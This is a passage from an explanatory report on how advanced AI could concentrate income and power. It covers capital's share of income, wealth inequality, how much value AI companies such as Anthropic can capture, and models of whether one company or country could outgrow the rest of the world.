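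Albrecht's 30% is mostly obsolescence. A graphics chip loses value long before it breaks because next year's chip is better, and he argues that faster AI progress will raise this cost. But the same progress makes new machines cheaper. If the price of a robot falls from $100,000 to $70,000 in a year, its owner loses $30,000, but $100,000 of savings then buys 43% more robots. The old robot also still works as well as before. Obsolescence can deter investors who fear buying too early, but it limits the number of working machines much less than wear and tear at the same rate would.

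At a high elasticity of substitution, capital's share rises only if capital grows faster than labour, which depends on how much work each person can do as well as on the number of workers. If better tools and training raised what each worker could do by 10% a year while owners added 8% more capital a year, capital's share would fall. But an industry that doubled every two years would grow by about 41% a year, faster than any plausible improvement in human workers.

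Albrecht is right that nothing guarantees high returns forever, and land or energy will run short eventually. But his model divides all income between labour and capital, with no separate share for natural resources. If robots stopped being profitable because the good sites for solar panels were taken, the owners of those sites could charge more, and workers whom robots could replace would gain nothing. Natural resources now receive around 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% only if solar panels and robot factories fill the planet.

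Power could also become concentrated without the capital share rising forever. A few decades at a share of 80% would be enough to change who can afford to influence a government.

### Hardware and software

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach the same conclusion as Trammell and Patel with a model that separates physical capital from the instructions that direct it. Physical capital, including robots and computer chips, does the work, while people and AI supply the instructions. Each is of little use without the other, so whichever grows more slowly limits output and earns more of the income.

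How income divides between workers and owners depends on how AI combines with human thinking. If AI remains a tool, human judgement stays scarce and workers keep a stable share of income. If AI takes over some essential tasks but cannot do others, people move to the tasks that remain. AI's share of income rises, perhaps for a long time, and then shrinks as those human tasks become the bottleneck. If AI can do every essential task, human thinking is no longer scarce, because AI can supply as many instructions as the hardware can use. Income then goes to whoever owns the hardware.

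In this last case, the share of income paid for AI software also falls towards zero, after what may be a large temporary rise. AI companies may therefore not collect most of the gains, though this depends on how much competition they face. The result also requires the supply of AI instructions to keep growing faster than the stock of machines. If the two grew at the same rate, software would keep a positive share.

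The paper does not answer Albrecht's objection. It does not specify people's preferences, and it assumes that households will save enough to keep output growing, which is the point he disputes. Its agreement with Trammell and Patel therefore mainly shows that their result still holds when software and hardware are counted separately.

### What people might still sell

Buyers may want some things because a person made them. Robots might play a violin concerto perfectly, and audiences might still pay to hear a human violinist. Trammell shows that even a mild taste for such things could keep labour's share high. In his example, a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods (*K*) and human performances (*L*) is

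*u* = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and performances only 1, but each extra good adds less than the last, while the number of performers stays the same. With one unit of performance per person, labour receives 9% of spending when there is one unit of goods per person, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten. At ten units, everyone has so many cars and clothes that they would value a concert ticket more than a doubling of their goods.

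Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because companies keep inventing new things. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once people had all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, they would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people spent it on new inventions such as cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today. Its share fell because rivals kept bringing out alternatives, not because Americans stopped liking it. AI could invent alternatives to human performances much faster than people invented sodas.

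Time also limits demand for human services such as live concerts. A concert takes up an evening that could be spent on something else, and people would go less often if machine-made entertainment became much better. This limit would be tighter if most income went to a few owners, because their extra wealth would not give them more hours in the day.

Some buyers may also never have enough machines. Two countries in an arms race each want more weapons than the other, so doubling both arsenals does not reduce the value of the next missile. Two rich people competing to own the most capital would behave the same way, and Trammell argues that this rivalry alone could in principle drive capital's share of income to 100%. The controllers in the scenario favour these kinds of spending, which would create little demand for singers.

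Tastes are hard to predict, however, and Trammell grants that he may be wrong. Chess fans already spend more to watch people than to watch stronger computer players. But performing for audiences would have to grow enormously to replace other work, since wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Nursing and teaching employ many more people, but it is unclear how many patients and parents would pay extra for a person if a robot did the job better.

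### Who owns the capital

A high capital share would not cause much inequality if everyone owned the same amount of capital. But capital is spread less evenly than labour, because each person has only one brain and one body but can accumulate any amount of capital and pass it on.

The Gini coefficient measures this kind of inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well over 0.9. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of those shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

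If everyone held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100% would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75, the present figure for wealth. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, often because they have borrowed against future pay. A young doctor with large student debts is poor in terms of wealth, but her salary will probably make her comfortable. Full automation could eliminate that salary while she still owed the debts.

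The kinds of assets that poorer people own put them at a further disadvantage. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is property, usually the family home. A house doesn't help produce robots, chips or electricity. Its land could become valuable if factories and solar farms needed the space, but at present the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, neither of which automated industry needs.

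Differences in saving would then widen the gaps in wealth. Richer people have tended to save a larger fraction of their income, and high returns would make this matter more. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90% of its investment income while the other reinvests 50%. If both earn 5% a year, the first family will be 1.8 times as rich as the second after 30 years. If both earn 20%, it will be about eight times as rich. Today, more saving lowers returns and raises wages, which limits how far wealth diverges. After full automation, neither effect would be strong enough to limit it much.

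The rich also tend to earn higher returns on their investments. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments had the highest returns, and he credited their better managers and wider choice of investments. AI could give small savers much better advice, but it would not let them invest in most private companies. Young companies often grow fastest while still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own shares. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

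Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue, because more of a company's value now lies in secret technology that outsiders cannot easily judge. They admit that AI might make such companies easier to value, or small savings easier to pool. If the largest AI developers sold shares to the public, small investors would share in later growth, though they would probably have missed the earliest and fastest years. This prediction is a weaker part of the argument than the present concentration of shares, since a rule change or a few large stock-market listings could alter the trend.

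New businesses have also let founders with little money become richer than the heirs of old industrial families, which has kept wealth from staying in the same families. If AI starts and runs the companies, people with little money can no longer get rich this way, because whoever owns the AI also owns the companies it starts.

Inheritance would matter more for a similar reason. Today, young people use their wages to buy assets that they live on in old age. Without substantial wages, they would depend on what their parents gave them, and they could wait longer for it if their parents lived longer. An heir who wasted a fortune could not rebuild it by working. Rich families might therefore make more use of trusts that stop their descendants from spending the money. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest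 at the start, saved the most and took the right amount of risk.

Their conclusion also depends on property rights surviving. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from their assumptions but considers the assumptions implausible. He asks why people rather than AI systems would own most of the capital, and why governments or anyone else would respect a claim to a galaxy. AI ownership is less of a worry if AI does what its owners tell it. But officials with robotic armies could still take investors' property as easily as tax it, and wealth would then belong to whoever controlled the armies rather than to its legal owners.

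### If labour keeps part of the income

Much of this holds even if Albrecht is right and labour keeps, say, 30% of income. Share ownership would be as concentrated as before, and owning a house in Kansas City would still give someone little stake in robots. Large investors would still be able to invest in private companies before others could. These differences would apply to 70% of national income instead of less than half.

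Wealth could also concentrate without limit in an economy where building eventually stops. In Albrecht's model, building stops when the return is just enough to satisfy savers. But people differ in patience, and a return that just satisfies the most patient will be too low for everyone else. The others would gradually spend their assets until the most patient owned nearly all the capital, even though capital's share of income stayed well below 100%.

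Wages would limit how unequal incomes could become. If one person owned all the capital, everyone else earned the same wage, and wages made up 30% of total income, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.7. That is above South Africa's record but well below the limit of 1 that full automation would allow. Young people could still save from their pay, and a person who lost a fortune could earn part of it back.

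How most workers would fare depends on who earns the wages as well as on the size of the labour share. Trammell points out that a few famous entertainers might receive most of the wages. If the labour share were 20% but went mainly to footballers and singers, the typical worker would be little better off than if it were zero.

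## Whether AI companies could keep the gains

If owners receive most of the income from automated industry, AI companies may not be the owners who gain most, because a firm captures only the part of its product's value to buyers that it can charge for. If a program saves a hospital $1 million a year and the hospital pays $50,000 for it, the developer captures at most 5% of the value. The hospital, its patients and its insurers keep the rest.

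### What innovators have kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create. He treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of production. At first, the innovator can keep its price above the new cost and earn more than a normal return on capital. Then rivals copy the method, the price falls, and buyers receive the saving. To measure these extra profits, he compared productivity, prices and profits in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this advantage faded by about 20% a year.

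A simple formula combines the two numbers:

share kept = initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + rate of fading)

The discount rate is how much less a gain counts for each year of delay. At 9% a year, the formula gives 7% × 9 ÷ 29, or about 2.2%. If the advantage faded by only 5% a year, innovators would keep 4.5%. Even if it never faded, they would keep no more than the initial 7%.

The 2% figure is an average over half a century of mostly small improvements, many of which nobody could patent or hide. Some firms kept a far larger share, and even 2% of an enormous gain can make a founder one of the richest people alive.

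AI could differ from the average in both the initial share of the gains that a company keeps and the rate at which that share fades. Most customers of a leading AI company send questions to its computers and never receive the model itself, so they cannot take it apart as they could a new loom. The company can also charge by use, which collects more from the customers who gain more. Both features could raise the initial share. That share could then fade faster or slower than average. Rivals now match most AI advances within months, but a company whose AI did its research might advance too quickly for them to catch up.

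### How a leader could keep more

AI that can do AI research helps to build better AI, which then does the research faster. A rival three months behind in time could end up far behind in ability. Suppose customers can get whatever the leader was selling three months ago almost free. The leader can then charge only for what its newest model adds, and that depends on how fast the value of AI is growing:

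largest share it could capture = 1 − 2^(−lag ÷ time for the value to double)

| Time for the value of the best AI to double | Most that a three-month lead could capture |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 6% |
| 1 year | 16% |
| 6 months | 29% |
| 3 months | 50% |
| 1 month | 88% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that no other company has a model as good as the leader's. But they show why a short lead could become very profitable if progress sped up.

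Progress has sped up at least at one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that AI's help with research probably explained most of the difference. METR (2026) had challenged Anthropic's own account in May, finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration.

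If rivals stayed three months behind while the pace of progress doubled, the leader's possible share would nearly double in the slower rows of the table. But METR measured Anthropic's speed without measuring the gap between it and its rivals, who can also use AI for research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

Money could reinforce a technical lead. More revenue buys more computing power, which helps to produce the next model, as Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Few newcomers could match Anthropic's spending commitments, which total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the part due within a year at $70 billion.

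But much of this money will go to chip makers and the owners of data centres, who may have more market power than the AI companies. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, warns that a cloud company could favour its own AI models over those of competitors. Suppliers also share in the gains as investors. Amazon, which rents computers to Anthropic, recorded a $50.5 billion rise in the value of its Anthropic stock in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

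Customers may also find it hard to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that half of any lead on benchmarks disappears within six to twelve months, but that the cost of switching suppliers does not. Many businesses now use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in testing and approving their software, and to switch they would have to rebuild those systems around a competitor's model. But MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use. These customers can send easy work to a cheaper model at any time and leave only the hard work with Claude. AI may also make switching easier, since it is good at rewriting old software.

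### Rivals, free models and factory owners

A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second network of pipes under the same streets would be wasteful. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly, because training one is very expensive while answering one more question costs little.

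Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that whether one company can dominate depends on the cost of training compared with the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost OpenAI about $1 billion, and the company expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025, so the market had room for several firms. Followers also pay much less than leaders. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and about a year and a half later the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib also don't expect the company with the most users to pull ahead the way Facebook did, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems that engineers design, and users' data adds little.

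This is a good argument against a monopoly based on the cost of training, but a weaker one against a monopoly based on speed. Followers catch up cheaply because they can study published methods and query the leader's models. A leader that kept its best model for its own use would make catching up harder, but it would lose the revenue from selling that model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do the most to hold prices down. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January at four months. The lag was close to ten months at the end of 2024, according to yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

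The gap in useful ability is probably wider. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Raschka's comparison also leaves out the stronger models that laboratories have not released. Even a free model needs chips and electricity to run, so cheap models could shift profits to data centre owners without lowering customers' bills much.

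With a lead of a few months over open models, closed developers still have plenty to sell. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a market in which open models drive down the price of tasks that AI can already do, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The leading closed developers also compete with one another. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that this happened in 2026, and Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes both companies as being in a price war with Chinese competitors.

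Even a company whose AI had no equal would have to bargain with the owners of land, mines and factories. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, uses the example of American AI that directs workers in existing German factories. If a factory earned $100 million a year without AI and $300 million with it, a single seller of AI could charge nearly $200 million. If a second seller's slightly worse AI would raise earnings to $250 million, and competition kept its price near its running costs, the seller of the best AI could charge only about $50 million more than the second seller. With two equally good sellers, the factory's owners would keep nearly all the gain. A company that owns a scarce step in the supply chain, such as ASML, could do better still by threatening to wait for the leader's nearest rival.

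AI companies would still be large under wide competition, but their profits could be a small share of world output. Goldstein and Salib imagine that by 2045 the world economy has grown to $672 trillion and four AI companies have automated 6% of it. Each has revenue of $10 trillion a year, but competition holds profits to 1% of sales, as in American grocery shops. Their combined profit is $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output. At 15% of sales, it would be $6 trillion, still under 1% of world output. Goldstein and Salib think the gains could then reach ordinary people and small businesses, but accept that a chip maker with market power might take those gains instead.

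### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed expensive computing power bought on short contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, the company made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the previous quarter. Lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have taken in.

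Anthropic could still earn large rents despite the loss. A company whose revenue grows twelvefold in a year has to pay for capacity before it has the customers, and long contracts should make its computing cheaper. The 15% is not rent, because pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders, who also expect an ordinary return on their money. The price cuts are better evidence of competition, though they have been small so far.

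Nobody can calculate a Nordhaus share from these accounts, because they do not include what customers gained. Anthropic captured at most 10% if Claude was worth $170 billion to customers in that quarter, but could have captured up to 85% if it was worth $20 billion.

Investors clearly expect substantial profits later. Anthropic sold its first public shares in November at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The valuation briefly passed $2 trillion on the first morning (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). If shareholders want a return of 10% a year, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies a steady profit of about $150 billion a year. That would be among the largest profits any company has made, but it is only 0.14% of present world output. Investors who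 expected Anthropic to end up with most of the world's industry should have paid far more, unless they doubted that shareholders would ever receive the profits.

Shareholders may also have little say in how a company uses its profits. The Next Web reports that Anthropic planned several classes of shares that would give its founders outsized control. Millions of pension savers could therefore share in a company's gains while a few people decided what it built.

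### One company against the world

A company is unlikely to end up with most of the world's output just by selling AI, even at high margins. It would also have to own the mines, factories and robots. In an appendix to Forethought's paper, Davidson works out how that might happen.

The company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps because it is the first to automate AI research. It protects its lead by buying up most of the world's computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It then controls nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality. But production also needs physical capital, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

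Suppose it begins with $1 trillion of such capital and reinvests everything. After nine doublings it has

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else owns. At one doubling a month this takes nine months, and at one a year it takes nine years. If learning halved the doubling time after every three doublings, as in the earlier example of robot production, it would take a little over five years.

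The starting amount matters less than how fast everyone else grows. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale, the largest ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Starting from that sum would add fewer than four doublings. If the company doubled its capital every year and the rest of the world doubled its own every three years, the company would overtake the rest of the world in 13 years, but if both grew equally fast, it would never do so.

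The company also has to keep its monopoly on AI for most of this time. If its capital doubled every month and its lead lasted three months, it would own $8 trillion of capital when its rivals caught up, or 2% of what the rest of the world had. Other owners could then use the rivals' AI to expand their own factories. If its capital doubled once a year, the company would need a lead of years, but open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones today.

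Davidson's estimate of about a year per doubling assumed AI that had only just matched people at all mental work, and on that basis he would have bet against one company outgrowing the world. He later added that the comparison should start from the much more capable AI that might exist after a burst of automated research, which made the outcome more plausible to him. Even with better AI, doubling every month would require building power stations and opening mines within weeks.

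### What a government could do

All these machines would be on some government's territory and use its roads, ports and power grid. Davidson expects the government to have strong reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could use it to make weapons. He also expects the company to lobby, fight in court and make officials depend on its services.

A tax on profits may collect little from an AI company while it is growing. The US federal rate is 21%, but companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that spent all its profits on more machines might therefore owe almost nothing until it stopped expanding. Congress could change the deduction, but it would have to act while it could still make the company pay.

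Antitrust law is narrow in purpose and slow. American law forbids a company to gain or protect a monopoly by shutting out its rivals, but allows it to win one with a better product. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025. Capital that doubled every year would have grown about thirtyfold in those five years.

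Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action against generative AI at this stage, and Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now even if the industry turned out to be a natural monopoly. They argue that high profits reward invention and that followers soon compete them away. This advice is reasonable while the followers are three months behind, but it would be dangerous if a leader were about to pull away, because a court might not be able to undo the result. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* treats a nationalised supply of computing power as a last resort.

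Nationalisation would be quicker if Congress agreed. The federal government took over most American railways at the end of 1917, ran them until 1920 and paid the owners for using them. The Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. If the government paid Anthropic's shareholders the market price, it would be paying them in advance for the rents that investors expected. The public would gain only from profits beyond what investors had expected.

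A president might also try to use emergency powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill national defence orders before others. It does not obviously let the president take over a company. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to, and he gave them back.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

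In 2026 the American government came into open conflict with Anthropic, a leading AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk when it would not remove its guardrails. That label is for suppliers whose products might let an enemy spy on or sabotage government systems. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used two laws to remove Claude from the military and other federal agencies.

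Anthropic challenged the designations under both laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

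Anthropic and the government could do without each other because the government had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers. The dispute helped cause a spike in use that briefly took Claude to the top of an American app chart, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Anthropic then held the largest share sale in history. Losing government work did not stop its growth, which suggests that a boycott would not stop a company from outgrowing its rivals.

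Officials did not try to seize Anthropic's models or limit its expansion, so the case is little evidence of whether they could. The appeals court's reasoning may matter more than the designation itself. Every developer can influence its own models, so a government could make the same argument against any company whose AI ran power stations or arms factories. If there had been only one supplier, however, the government could not have acted on that argument without giving up the AI.

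### Who would control whom

A dominant AI company and its government could have several kinds of relationship, depending on which side can refuse the other. A state controls a company when officials can direct its production or replace its managers, as the American government could with the railways in wartime. The government can then take the gains through taxes and ownership, but the wider population benefits only if the government is accountable to them.

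A company captures a state when officials keep their legal powers but depend on the company too much to use them against it. They might rely on it for revenue, for military systems or for advice on decisions about the company itself. Apex reaches this position in Hadshar's story. A government can make this less likely by keeping a second supplier and enough expert staff to check the company's claims.

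In a joint arrangement, the company needs the government's land, permits and armed force, and the government needs the company's AI and engineers. The council in the opening scenario works this way. This kind of arrangement may be the easiest to reach, because neither side has to defeat the other, and it could also be the hardest for outsiders to challenge. Officials who share in the company's power have less reason to tax the company or break it up, and its leaders have less reason to expose abuses by officials.

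Power can also pass gradually from a company to a state. In the eighteenth century the English East India Company conquered much of India with its own army, while shareholders in Parliament defended its interests. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, put its political decisions under a government board in 1784 and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858. Indians paid for both company and Crown rule through their taxes but had almost no say in how they were governed.

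## Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country could dominate the world without conquering anyone if its economy grew far larger than all the others combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that lets its holder dominate everyone else. People usually imagine winning one with weapons. In Forethought's paper on outgrowing the world, Davidson asks whether growth alone could be enough, setting aside whether other countries would attack the leader first.

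Under the familiar kind of growth, exponential growth, output rises by a constant percentage each year, and countries growing at the same rate keep their relative sizes. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both double at that pace, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

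After full automation, the percentage itself might rise. More output would pay for more robots, which would produce more output, and a larger industry would also learn faster. Davidson represents this faster-than-exponential (superexponential) growth with an equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *Y*(*t*) is its output after *t* years, and *k* sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1:

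| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Larger country's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 100% |

In year 50 the larger country's output becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can hold only until energy, materials or construction time slow growth. Davidson reckons output would have to double every couple of years until then for the leader to end up with the vast majority of world output. He thinks this is possible, but notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth nearly that much.

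The equation also assumes that a country's growth rate depends on its own size. Self-replication alone would not make this true, because if a robot factory can build another in a year, a small country's factories double as fast as a large country's. Size helps because a larger industry does more research and moves further down the learning curve, but this gives a country an advantage over others only if it keeps what it learns to itself.

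### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy than like several. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and, according to the equation, would outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that the leader, or the group of countries it trades with, needs to start with more than half of world output.

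He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, so the rise must be in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3. The comparison is loose, because Britain started with a tiny share and never came near half. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they would not need such a rise if they could act together.

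But no country makes everything it needs. Chips pass through many countries on their way to a data centre, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover what firms such as ASML already know. Davidson imagines that a complete end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its old level in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead.

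The weak assumption is that both sides would lose equally. A country that led in AI but bought its chip-making machines abroad could lose much more than its suppliers, at least until it had built replacements. It might also run short of chips for its AI, which would put its lead at risk.

A group of countries might also hesitate to stop trading with the rest, for fear that some of its own members would later be excluded in the same way. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of output. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule against forming such groups at all. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc of countries with a shared ideology, since no smaller group within it would have the same reason to break away. It would not stop a single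 country either, because its government could prevent half of its economy from splitting off.

### Copying the leader

Technological diffusion is the spread of techniques from the leader to others by trade, copying, hiring or theft. Davidson considers it the best reason to doubt that one country could outgrow the rest. In the twentieth century Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States, largely by adopting methods already developed elsewhere. AI techniques have spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when given more computing time before answering. Davidson believes that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques to build its R1 model.

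To stop this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales as well as catch spies, because customers who buy access to an AI model can train other models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. It would be making its own country poorer for a time in order to make others even poorer. American companies would also want to sell AI to foreign factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The first self-replicating robots might then be built mostly abroad, where each generation would build the next.

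Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, and obedient AI would help it control what companies sold. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their current controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Shutting out other democracies would offend many Americans and cost them money.

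### What a few months could be worth

Kokotajlo thinks diffusion would be a much weaker obstacle. In comments on Davidson's paper, he argued that human engineers need months or years to take a new product apart, work out how it was made and set up production, however fast the country that invented it is moving. Spying would also get harder once AI systems did the secret work, since there would be no human employees to bribe or recruit.

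The effect of a fixed delay depends on how fast the leader is growing. If a follower repeats everything the leader does after a certain lag, and the two started out the same size, then

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Ratio with a six-month lag | Ratio with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 4 |
| 3 months | 4 | 256 |
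| 1 month | 64 | 17 million |

Followers stay close even when growth is very fast if copying speeds up along with everything else, but otherwise a delay that hardly matters today could become decisive. Kokotajlo considers it obvious that the United States could outgrow the world under the very rapid progress of AI 2027. He argues that China, or perhaps even Israel, could do the same with a six-month lead if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But he accepts that Israel would probably fail if the United States had more than ten times its computing power, because the Americans would catch up too quickly.

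Davidson replied that the followers would have AI to help them, either their own or rented from the leader, and that designing a machine should be easier with a finished example to study. He conceded that AI six months behind might be too weak to keep up during a burst of automated research, but argued that the burst would end and the followers would soon have AI almost as good. If building up physical industry still took years after that, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the research burst and the industrial buildup to overlap, so that the leader would already own most of the useful machines by the time the followers were ready.

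Israel produces about 0.5% of world output. To produce more than all other countries combined, it would have to grow about 200-fold while they stood still, which takes between seven and eight doublings. With a six-month lead, its output would have to double every three and a half weeks, starting almost immediately. At one doubling a year, it would need a lead of nearly eight years. A large country would need much less growth. The United States could go from a quarter of world output to more than half in fewer than two doublings, so a lead of about a year and a half could be enough even at one doubling a year.

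Kokotajlo gives at least a 5% chance that very advanced AI could design and build molecular machines in under three months, which would make the faster pace possible. Without such machines or something similar, construction alone would take too long for a small country to win.

### RAND's model of early leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead in AI lasts. Sytsma compares two economies, a leader and a follower, on three measures: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that the economy's own dynamics keep widening until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance.

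When hardware is plentiful, two of the gaps are enough to show how this happens. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of AI and *z* the gap in its use:

yearly change in *x* = *β* × *z* − *c* × *x*

yearly change in *z* = *ρ* × *x* − *d* × *z*

The leader learns from using AI more (*β*), and better AI gets used more (*ρ*). Meanwhile copying closes the gap in quality at rate *c*, and the follower's own adoption closes the gap in use at rate *d*. A lead then grows on its own if

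*β* × *ρ* > *c* × *d*

In one of Sytsma's examples, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, and *c* and *d* are both 0.2. The lead grows because *βρ* (0.81) is greater than *cd* (0.04), even though copying alone would halve the gap in quality in three and a half years. In another example, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1, and *c* and *d* are both 0.25. The lead fades because *βρ* (0.005) is less than *cd* (0.0625).

If AI does AI research, *c* can become negative, which means that a lead in quality helps the leader improve faster. The lead then grows regardless of the other numbers, as long as hardware is plentiful. A shortage of hardware slows the leader but can protect the lead, because the richer economy can afford to build more chip plants and data centres.

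Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. The two economies converged in about 21% of runs. In another 28% the gap was widening slowly, and the leader ended up about 30% richer on average. In the remaining 51% the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. A longer head start made these extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the economies converged.

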